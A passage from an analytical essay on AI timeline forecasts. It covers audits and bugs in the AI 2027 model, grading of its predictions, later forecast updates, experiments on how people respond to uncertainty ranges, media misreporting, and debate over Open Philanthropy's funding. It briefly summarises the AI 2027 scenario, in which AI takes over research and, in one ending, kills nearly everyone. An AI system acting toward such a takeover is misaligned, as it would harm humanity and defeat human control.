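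Several of titotal's other findings concerned the gap between the forecast and its description:

- The write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, but the simulation never used it. The forecasters typed in their own dates, which Lifland said the curve had "informed".
- A graph that the authors circulated as their prediction did not come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling was 15% easier, where the code used 10%.
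- When titotal ran the simulation backwards, it implied that AI research was moving 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

That last mismatch came from a bug, and fixing it delayed the median by about nine months. Together with fixes for problems found by another reader, Peter Johnson, and a few small changes of the group's own, the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group had advertised a bounty for criticism and paid both men $500. Lifland first commented under the audit that the criticisms would not move the overall median significantly, but he later edited the comment to say that they plausibly would.

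Hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* before its release, according to its authors, although some saw only parts of it and probably few read the code. The bug was found within about two months of publication, after almost a million people had visited the website. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, says that posting a detailed wrong answer is how one gets thoughtful criticism. Kokotajlo had earlier given such criticism himself. When the OpenAI forecaster Ted Sanders published an analysis, Kokotajlo commented that its estimate of the cost of running transformative AI, eight to ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, was far too high.

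titotal drew a harsher lesson and declined to offer a rival model, on the grounds that a precise forecast would only make people overconfident. The audit gives some support for this. Two three-parameter curves fitted METR's eleven data points almost equally well, and by 2030 one had reached infinity while the other stood at a few months. Six stories that titotal could tell about the same data put a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on its own blog. It replied that people must act on some view of the date, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

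The correction moved the median forecast from August 2027 to November 2029, further from the group's expectations of November 2026. The original model's bugs may have made its forecast earlier while an omission made it later, or the group's latest forecast may also be too early. Correcting the errors improved the model, but it is too soon to say whether it made the forecast date more accurate.

### Grading the scenario and missing the acceleration

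*AI 2027* describes events month by month, so its authors could grade it before 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August to between 70% and 90%.

The average covers very uneven results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The average also depends on the method used. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. The forecasters graded their own predictions and, to their credit, led with the lower figure.

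The faulty graph made the forecast harder to grade. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace expected from a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace expected from the circulated curve. Anyone who judged the forecast by the graph would have thought it was failing on a measure where the model's prediction was close.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. The simple version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That takes 21 months, so the forecast date for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

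The full model gave similar dates whether it used uplift, revenue or time horizons. The forecasters called this "a somewhat encouraging sign" about the robustness of their forecasts and said they were somewhat more confident. Their ranges were still wide. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. These ranges assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

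Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The update put progress five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. It now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.

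The surprise may be smaller than it looks. METR said it would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3 times, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 1.2x. Lifland and colleagues also wrote quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

If the central estimate is right, though, the forecasters surprisingly understated their uncertainty about an intermediate quantity only three months ahead. All three August ranges for an Automated Coder include dates in 2027, so the forecasters' new expectations don't contradict them, but a range running to 2070 is very hard to refute. The three methods agreed despite the error, probably because they shared most of the same model.

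Publishing a model that simulates the path to a Superhuman AI Researcher, as well as its arrival date, at least gave the forecasters something to update. They kept only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026, and the median arrival date in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May made the dates later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The filtered figure is the least reliable of these, because filtering discards more than 96% of Kokotajlo's runs and the rest come from a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong.

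The authors also changed their estimate of how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. Their original model used 4.5 months. By December 2025 they thought 5.5 to 6 months more likely, and in April 2026 they returned to between 4 and 4.5 after new AI models continued the faster trend. Their dates therefore moved partly because they were unsure whether a recent speed-up would last.

### How other forecasters did

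Forecasters who used no compute model mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

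| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
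| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, which asked about unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Given these other forecasts, Cotra's lateness is not a particular reason to distrust compute-based forecasting. The tournament inputs in Hadshar's comparison suggest that a reader who consulted superforecasters in 2020 instead of Bio Anchors would probably have got a later date.

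Todd also checked his own stated ranges. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell inside the range or looked likely to, and for the other two it was far above. If the ranges were meant to hold 80% of the time, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time. Five forecasts are too few to show that he was overconfident, and these five weren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the faster trend continued, it raised the mathematics scores, the programming scores and the time horizons together.

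Much of the evidence against Bio Anchors and the AI Futures Project's more cautious dates comes from the same event, which is that AI progress sped up and stayed fast. A dozen forecasts that all came out too slow may therefore amount to little more than one observation. They are weaker evidence of how often forecasters' ranges fail in general, and if progress slowed in 2027, many of the same people's dates would look too early.

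The record is different for economic effects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, so her median could still turn out better than her inputs if businesses are slow to use what AI can do. The record also depends on the period chosen. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, people in the Bay Area's rationalist community were already predicting short timelines in 2016, after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Todd's 18 months were a good time to have forecast fast progress, but a scorecard that began in 2016 would have to include those earlier predictions.

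## Experiments on how readers take ranges and caveats

Cotra and the AI Futures Project each published a headline date along with reasons to doubt it, and relied on readers to keep the doubts in mind. Researchers have tested how people respond to stated doubts about other kinds of numbers, mostly statistics on Covid-19, unemployment and the weather. Their experiments measure how much people trust the number, how much they trust whoever produced it, and what they then believe or do. Forecasters with a very uncertain estimate should want people to trust the number less but keep trusting the forecasters.

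*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) separates direct uncertainty, which concerns the number itself and can be given as a range, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. Cotra's spread of dates is an example of the first, and her admission that she had barely researched algorithmic progress is an example of the second. The main experiments on trust tested only direct uncertainty.

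### Ranges and bare warnings

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 10,519 people in 12 countries, run between March and May 2020. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care. One group read nothing more. Another also saw "(range between 10% and 34%)", and a third also read that there was some uncertainty about the percentage and "it could be somewhat higher or lower". All three groups then gave ratings from 1 to 7.

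| Average rating | Figure alone | With the range | With the bare warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 3.70 | 3.87 | 4.08 |
| Trust in the number | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | 4.67 | 4.61 | 4.55 |

The range slightly lowered trust in the number, but its effect on trust in the producers was too small to distinguish from zero. The bare warning lowered trust in both. But the wording explained only about 0.6% of the variation in trust in the number, while people's country of residence explained about 8%.

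A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, compared current figures with forecasts. Some people read that about 555 people a day had died of Covid-19 in the past week (range 439 to 698), and others that about 591 a day were expected to die in the coming week (range 371 to 1,081). The bare warning lowered trust in the number from 4.12 to 3.76, but this time it had no measurable effect on trust in the producers. The range did not lower trust in the number or the producers. These results held for both the current figure and the forecast, though a forecast for next week is a much more modest claim than one for 2052.

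Four earlier online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, had similar results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) pooled them and found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a warning without a range lowered it by 0.55. The range lowered trust in the source by 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the warning lowered it by 0.21. One of the experiments used migration figures, because opinion on migration is divided. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they responded to the stated uncertainty much as everyone else did.

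The same researchers also tried this on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers of a live article saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who had seen the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. These readers rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7 for trustworthiness. Readers may not start with that much trust in an AI forecaster they have never heard of.

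One set of contrary results comes from *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020), which reports five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans. According to Kerr and colleagues, people who saw an estimate of future Covid-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. The difference probably isn't due to the estimate being a forecast, since the UK study tested that. But Kreps and Kriner asked about scientists in general rather than the people behind one figure, and American politicians were arguing over the models at the time.

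*Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), a Cornell University news release about the same work, reports that a quotation from New York's Democratic governor disparaging virus models reduced support for using them to guide reopening by 13%. Criticism from Republicans had no effect, apparently because people expected it. If this carries over to AI, criticism of a forecast with an early date might reduce trust more when it comes from someone who also thinks AI is dangerous.

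Stanford News (2019) describes an experiment in which Americans trusted scientists' predictions of sea level rise more when the predictions included a best and a worst case. That added trust could be lost when the scientists also acknowledged that they didn't know exactly how climate change would unfold. People seem to accept uncertainty more readily when its limits are stated.

That is awkward for compute-based forecasts, which contain both ranges and caveats. Cotra could give a range for the computation required under each anchor, but she also had to say that there might be no anchor that applies and that the model left out other obstacles. Omitting those caveats would have made the report less honest.

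### Whether readers notice the range

A range may leave trust in a number unchanged because readers ignore it. In the UK study, people who saw that next week's daily deaths might be from 371 to 1,081 rated the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw only "about 591" (3.94 against 3.99). Those who saw the range may have ignored it, or they may have already assumed a similar amount of uncertainty, since people generally know that forecasts can be wrong.

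That assumption may be good enough for a weather forecast or a weekly death count, but it probably isn't for AI timelines, because readers can't tell from the year 2052 that an input ranges over 22 orders of magnitude. A forecaster should worry if readers still trust the number after seeing such a range.

The width of a range may also have little effect on readers. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues put a range of about 5% either side of the number of unemployed people in the UK, and halved or doubled it for other participants. The width had no clear effect on how uncertain the figure seemed. Each person saw only one version and could not tell whether 5% was a lot, so the result is weak evidence about ranges wide enough to look strange without a comparison.

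The format made more difference. About 1,200 people, in eight groups, read a news report that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Four of the wordings show how differently people can take similar information:

| Wording | Effect on trust in the number (7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000) | No clear change |
| Between 17,000 and 215,000 | Down by about 0.5 |
| 116,000 (±99,000) | Down by about 0.5 |
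| An estimated 116,000 | No clear change |

The word "estimated" preserved trust because people who read it considered the figure no more uncertain than did people who saw 116,000 alone. Cautious adjectives are therefore a poor substitute for a range.

The second row is relevant to Manski's proposal to publish bounds without a central number. Leaving out the central number lowered trust in the statistic, but not in the civil servants responsible for it. This is close to the ideal response for an author who believes the centre of the range means very little. But the result comes from a single experiment with about 150 people per group, and the comparisons between formats may not be stable. The ± format, for example, lowered trust in this experiment but had no significant effect in the migration experiment.

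### Decisions with and without odds

Trust matters less to a funder than whether a forecast leads to better decisions. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation supervised by the psychologist Susan Joslyn, tested this with a game about icy roads. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter days. Each day they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Good players won a little real cash.

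The best strategy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing exceeded $1,000 ÷ $6,000, or about 17%. The same rule applies to the funder considering a safety programme. All the students saw a forecast temperature, and some received more information with it. The table gives results for the students who began with the more accurate forecasts.

| Added to the temperature | Average loss per decision, compared with the best strategy | Trust in the forecast (out of 5) |
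|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 |
| Advice on whether to salt | $293 | 2.21 |
| The chance of freezing, as a percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| The number of "days like this" out of 100 on which it freezes | $205 | 2.82 |

Students who saw odds made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. They salted on 77% of the days when it was worthwhile and 16% of the days when it wasn't, compared with 70% and 26% for students who didn't see odds. The odds helped even though few students worked out the best strategy. Only two described dividing the cost by the penalty, which gives a cut-off of 17%, and those who reported using a percentage as their cut-off gave an average of 31%.

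Odds also helped when the forecasts got worse. In one half of the game, the average error doubled from 3.3°F to 6.5°F. Everyone made worse decisions, but students without odds did worst. Students with odds salted more often on days when they should have, while students without odds responded to the bad forecasts by salting less often on those days, a reaction that resembles Alexander's Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

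Students given advice without odds did hardly better than those given only the temperature. This is some evidence against replacing the number with advice, as the carbon fibre report did. But the students weren't told how the computer system produced its advice, whereas the report explained its reasoning. People may be more willing to follow advice when they can see the reasons for it.

Conditions in the game were more favorable to forecasters than they are in real life. LeClerc had made sure that the odds were reliable, so that freezing occurred about as often as they implied, and the students saw the outcome every day. Nobody knows whether the odds in an AI forecast are reliable, and a funder sees the outcome only once. The advantage of odds also disappeared among students who saw the less accurate forecasts first. They kept making worse decisions, and trusting the forecasts less, even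 after the forecasts improved. People whose first AI forecast proved inaccurate may similarly give too little weight to a better one.

Other experiments on behaviour have mixed results. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns summarise several in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. In one, Morton and colleagues (2011) found that people were less willing to take environmental action when the probability of extreme weather was given as a range instead of a single number. In another, Daoust and Bastien (2021) found that drawing an interval around forecasts of Covid-19 deaths changed neither trust in the figures nor support for preventive measures.

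Alarming projections can persuade readers more than ranges or caveats do. The Cornell release reports that messages focused on the worst Covid-19 projections raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mainly among people with less scientific knowledge. Kreps and Kriner warn that this support may shrink, or that people may lose trust in science, when the projections are later reversed.

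### When the number changes

AI forecasters revise their dates often, so it matters how readers react to a forecast that has changed. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective, and half that it was between 50% and 70% effective. The two groups trusted the official equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. Then they learned that newer research put its effectiveness nearer 40%. Trust and willingness fell in both groups, but fell further among people who had read the 60% figure. The gap in trust after the news was about a third of a standard deviation.

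Kerr and colleagues cite this result and ask whether a range would still protect a source if the true value fell outside it. In this case the source was protected even though the true value, 40%, was below the announced range. That is encouraging for forecasters, since the measured rate of algorithmic progress fell outside everything Cotra had cited. However, the uncertain announcement differed in other ways too. The official explained why a precise figure wasn't possible, admitted there might be unknowns, and said the vaccine would "hopefully" bring infections down. Any of these could have helped protect the source.

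Stedtnitz and colleagues better isolated the effect of giving a range. In December 2020 they surveyed 2,165 people in the UK about a hypothetical vaccine, telling some that it was 90% effective and others that it was 90% effective with a likely range of 83% to 97%. The range did not make people less willing to be vaccinated. After an update put effectiveness at 83%, people who had seen the range were more willing to be vaccinated than those who had seen only the 90% figure, and 30% of them said the result was about what they had expected, compared with 11% of the other group. The people who had seen the range did not rate the vaccine as clearly more effective than the other group did.

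In a parallel version about side effects, the estimate was 2 serious cases in 10,000, with a range of 1 to 6, and the update put it at 6. The range's effect on willingness was in the same direction but weaker, and not quite statistically significant. Some people also read a caveat explaining why the estimate was uncertain, including that side effects might emerge later. They rated the vaccine slightly less safe (by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale) than people who saw only the range.

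A range can also protect forecasters from blame. Batteux and colleagues describe earlier work in which people learned that a terrorist attack had happened and then saw the intelligence forecasts made before it. These people judged forecasters more credible and less blameworthy if they had expressed uncertainty. In a study of financial forecasts, people lost trust in forecasters who had been wrong without admitting uncertainty, but kept their investments. Similarly, someone could stop believing Cotra or Kokotajlo and still plan around their dates.

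### Remembering the number and losing the caveat

A number can influence people's estimates even when it is clearly irrelevant. In an experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. This effect, known as anchoring, is a serious problem for anyone who publishes a median and asks readers to discount it. Readers have less reason to ignore a median year than the participants had to ignore the wheel, because the median has at least some connection with the question.

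Tversky and Kahneman's participants, however, had to answer on the spot and had no range to work with. Readers of an AI forecast may already have a date in mind, or may have seen several conflicting forecasts. It would be useful to know how much estimates differ between people who read a published median with its caveats and people who see only the caveats and the range.

All of these experiments showed readers the caveat. But many people learn of a forecast from someone else's summary, and research on health news suggests that summaries often leave caveats out. The randomised trial *Claims of causality in health news* suggested wording to press offices, such as a statement that a study could not show cause and effect. Such a statement appeared in 20% of the resulting news stories when the press release included one, and in almost none when it didn't.

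Press offices could decline the suggested wording, so the comparison behind the 20% figure wasn't purely random. When the groups are compared as the researchers assigned them, 15% of stories contained such a statement where the researchers had suggested one and 10% where they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. By either measure, if each story had the same number of readers, roughly four in five would have missed the caveat.

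Including the caveat did not seem to put journalists off, since the trial found no loss of coverage. An earlier observational study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found that among press releases that made causal claims from correlational research, 63% of those with caveats led to news stories, compared with 47% of those without. Only about one release in seven contained a caveat. An AI forecaster has little to lose by putting the range and the main warning in the first sentence of a summary, and unlike Cotra's request about her graphics, this does not depend on strangers' cooperation.

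### Ranges much wider than any tested

None of these experiments used an AI forecast, and their ranges were far narrower than the one in Bio Anchors.

| Quantity | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| UK unemployment rate | 3.7% to 4.1% | 1.1 |
| Vaccine effectiveness | 50% to 70% | 1.4 |
| Expected daily deaths | 371 to 1,081 | 2.9 |
| Patients in their seventies needing hospital care | 10% to 34% | 3.4 |
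| Serious side effects per 10,000 people | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| Fall in unemployment | 17,000 to 215,000 | 13 |
| Carbon fibre market | Not published | More than 1,000 |
| Computation for transformative AI | About 22 orders of magnitude | 10²² |

The widest range tested covers little more than one order of magnitude. Kerr and colleagues note earlier evidence that people may trust very large ranges less. If so, a supplier reading a thousandfold range for the carbon fibre market might conclude, quite possibly correctly, that the analysts knew nothing.

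Orders of magnitude are also hard to show. Charts of computation usually have a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis is a factor of ten. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, about 2,000 US residents saw the same count of Covid-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and the scale changed what they understood and which policies they preferred. A reader could misjudge the spread in a compute forecast because a thousandfold gap takes up only three steps on the axis.

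The forecast is much closer to what researchers have tested when it is expressed in years. Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100, which were 11 and 80 years away when she wrote. The longer wait is about seven times the shorter one, roughly the same ratio as in the side-effects experiment. The evidence that ranges do little harm to trust therefore applies better to a range of dates than to a range of FLOP. But Cotra put more than a fifth of her probability after 2100 or on no date at all, so her full range had no upper end, unlike every numeric range in these trust experiments.

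## What the press, funders and forecasters made of two published forecasts

Bio Anchors and the AI Futures Project's scenario have both drawn enough comment to show what happened to their caveats once other people began repeating their forecast dates.

### The year in the title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story of AI with two endings. In one, companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and people survive. The foreword calls this "one of many possible futures", but also says the goal is "predictive accuracy". In both endings, AI takes over AI research in 2027. The authors thought that was the most likely year, but their medians were later.

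Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In February, two months before the scenario came out, it moved to 2028, a year later than the scenario's date. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, his blog post announcing the scenario, that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly.

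What readers learned about the date in April 2025 depended on where they looked:

| Place | Date given |
|---|---|
| Title and web address | 2027 |
| Foreword | 2027, as one of many possible futures |
| First footnote | A median of 2028 for Kokotajlo |
| Alexander's blog post | 2028 for Kokotajlo, later for others |

Alexander subtitled his post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", so readers who came from his blog saw the caveat before the forecast, while those who went straight to the website had to open a footnote to find it.

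The authors could be loose about the distinction too. Filan interviewed Lifland for his podcast, AXRP, some months before releasing the episode in August 2026. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team tried to choose the most likely timeline, then adds that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode or whatever".

### The articles of January 2026

After the group released its new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that it had postponed its forecast. The AI Futures Project responded with a list of their mistakes:

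| Mistake, according to the authors | Where they found it |
|---|---|
| Treating 2027 as a confident prediction | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old most likely year with a different kind of figure from the new model | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Taking Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

The faulty comparison made the revision look much larger than it was. Superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027 in the scenario, and the articles gave 2034 as the new date, a delay of more than six years. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, to the end of 2030, and Lifland told Filan that the most likely year had moved only to 2028 or 2029. The model's website also produced the 2034 date by setting every input to its median value, rather than by taking the median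 of many simulated runs, and the two can differ a good deal.

The website also opened with Lifland's settings, because he was the model's first author. A note beside the graphs said so, but journalists attributed the dates to Kokotajlo, who is better known.

The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* includes the most important caveat but still makes the faulty comparison. It calls 2027 "the most likely year", quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication, and gives his new estimate of "around 2030". It then reports a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now due in 2034, without explaining how these figures fit together. The charge of confusing the two forecasters applies less clearly here, since the article attributes 2034 to the group's model rather than to Kokotajlo by name.

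The Inc article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), is much further from the original. It begins by saying Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. No version of the scenario has people dying before 2030, and in one of the two endings they survive. The article also says he now forecasts superintelligence for 2034, so it seems to make the other two mistakes as well, although the authors list it only under the first.

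The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It wrote that comparing the wrong figures was an easy mistake because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". It changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's settings and published every median it could find for him and Lifland since 2018.

The group had moved the main caveat out of the footnote about two months before the articles appeared. On 22 November 2025, it added a paragraph to the foreword of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year and that the medians were "somewhat longer". Either the journalists didn't reread the foreword, which is quite possible since the news was about a different model on a different website, or they read it and saw no reason to change the comparison.

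We can't judge from this episode how accurate the coverage was overall, because the group was collecting mistakes. The episode is also some evidence against the view that forecasters should publish fewer numbers, because the journalists needed an old median to compare with the new one, and the most visible number was the year in the title.

### What persisted

The mistake was still being repeated nine months after the correction. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, Voss (2026) wrote in October that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. Neither year was his median at the time in question. The earlier articles had compared a most likely year with a model output, and Voss called both medians. The story was also out of date, because by October Kokotajlo had twice moved his forecast earlier and expected AI to fully automate coding in late 2027.

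Some readers also overlooked the second ending. Lifland told Filan that the authors wrote two endings partly because they feared a single one would make them seem too confident. Even if events otherwise followed the scenario, he put the chance that AI would kill everyone below 50%, and he said many of his co-authors had been close to 50%. Yet in July 2026, the summary of a Czech news story, Novinky.cz's *AI povede k vyhynutí lidstva, varoval odborník* (2026), described *AI 2027* as a forecast that AI and great-power rivalry would soon wipe out humanity.

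Critics have treated the extinction date as a prediction in its own right. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, calls the scenario a major source for many recent predictions of extinction and argues that no AI could move enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation so quickly. That is a fair objection to the race ending, and the authors had asked for detailed criticism. But they needed a year for that ending and had much less reason to pick 2030 than 2027. Lifland explained that they tried to get the main points right, then filled in many details they knew were individually unlikely.

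### Whether the title was worth it

The scenario reached a much larger audience than most forecasts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it and that it drew much attention from AI researchers and the media. Lifland said the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and mostly positive, even from some people who disagreed with it.

Lifland thought the name had drawn more attention to the date than the authors anticipated. Many people came to believe that powerful AI could arrive soon, as the authors intended. Others fixed on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the median. He was also disappointed that people wrote so few good alternative scenarios in response, although the group had offered prizes for them.

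Yudkowsky disliked the title from the start. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he says it traded credibility that the wider group of people worried about AI would need in 2027 for short-term gains. He hadn't complained before the release because he didn't expect complaining to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained, and recalled arguing for "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He then checked the team's survey results and found that his first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like" and his second "Crunchtime 2027". "What Superintelligence Looks Like" came third, and its proposed web address was superintelligence2027.com.

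Other people in the discussion defended the year. One doubted that any alternative would have attracted as much attention. Another pointed out that the scenario is mostly about when powerful AI will arrive and has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence is like, so Kokotajlo's third choice would have described it badly. A third thought the exact year would hardly matter, because nobody would object to the title if AI was plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared the authors criticism if it wasn't.

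Lifland called the title one contributing factor in the attention and gave a lot of the credit to Alexander, who had rewritten several drafts to make them more engaging. With a different title, the forecast might have found nearly as many readers and caused less confusion about the date, but nobody tested one, so it is hard to say how much the title mattered.

In July 2026 the group released *AI 2040*, which proposes slowing development so that superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. The year in the title is a goal, but people who remember 2027 as a prediction could easily mistake 2040 for the group's new prediction.

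### Whether Cotra's median governed grants

Bio Anchors had a smaller and more expert readership, and the dispute about its reception concerns money. Yudkowsky's 2025 post charges that Open Philanthropy's mistaken beliefs about AI "were in control of funding" and that the foundation promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". His main example is Cotra's median forecast, which was about thirty years away when she wrote. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that her report represented the foundation's view, as did a report by Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from AI at about 5%. He understood that views like these would determine whether his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), received grants.

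If Yudkowsky remembers those conversations correctly, they undermined one of Cotra's caveats, that her conclusions were not the foundation's institutional view. Shah, who had some contact with the foundation while he was at a centre it funded, broadly agrees with Yudkowsky about what it believed. Shah says that Open Philanthropy's view in 2020, if it had to be reduced to one, was a median of about thirty years and roughly a 10% chance of ruin, though this leaves out much detail. Outsiders therefore had good reason to discount the caveat, even though it was formally true.

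Shah disagrees about the grants. He thinks the median made little difference to which technical research the foundation supported, because funders usually prefer to prepare for early dates, when their money can change more. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who evidently wrote another reply, believes that most of the foundation's spending on AI safety was aimed at scenarios with earlier dates and higher risk than the official-sounding figures. He says many decisions would have been different if staff had assumed that AI was more than thirty years away.

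A funder whose median date for transformative AI is late can still spend mostly on early scenarios. Suppose a grant does ten times as much good if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as it does if AI arrives later. With Cotra's 18% chance of arrival by 2036, the early scenarios contribute 1.8 units of expected benefit and the later ones 0.82, so almost 70% of the expected benefit comes from the early scenarios. If the chance by 2036 were 50%, the grant's total expected benefit would rise from 2.62 units to 5.5. A funder with a late median might therefore choose much the same projects as one with an early median, but spend less on them or spend more slowly.

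Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, says he spent significant time working out what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He now gives more than a 50% chance of AGI by about 2031 and accepts that his earlier timelines might count as bad. But he thinks a forecaster can be wrong about a date and still make good decisions, much as a trader can know whether to buy a stock without estimating the full distribution of its future price. Many people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, and some wanted the foundation to fund anything that could plausibly absorb the money. He thinks following their advice would often have been worse than what the foundation did. Even if AGI is only a year away, he doesn't wish the foundation had been more eager to give money out.

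Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that researchers who receive money "just in case" AI comes soon, from a funder who mostly expects it to come late, tend to write papers that do more harm than good. He wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding or public promotion before ChatGPT, and had said at the outset that he wouldn't be impressed by tolerance of dissent or by public statements giving a 10% chance of AI by 2036. Shlegeris's account is relevant to funding, but it doesn't quite meet Yudkowsky's standard because it concerns an organisation with long timelines planning for early dates.

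Both accounts could be right, and both draw on the same distribution. Karnofsky and Shlegeris emphasised the chance of early arrival, which they say guided the grants, while Yudkowsky emphasised the median, which he thinks shaped outsiders' attitudes.

### Where the deference came from

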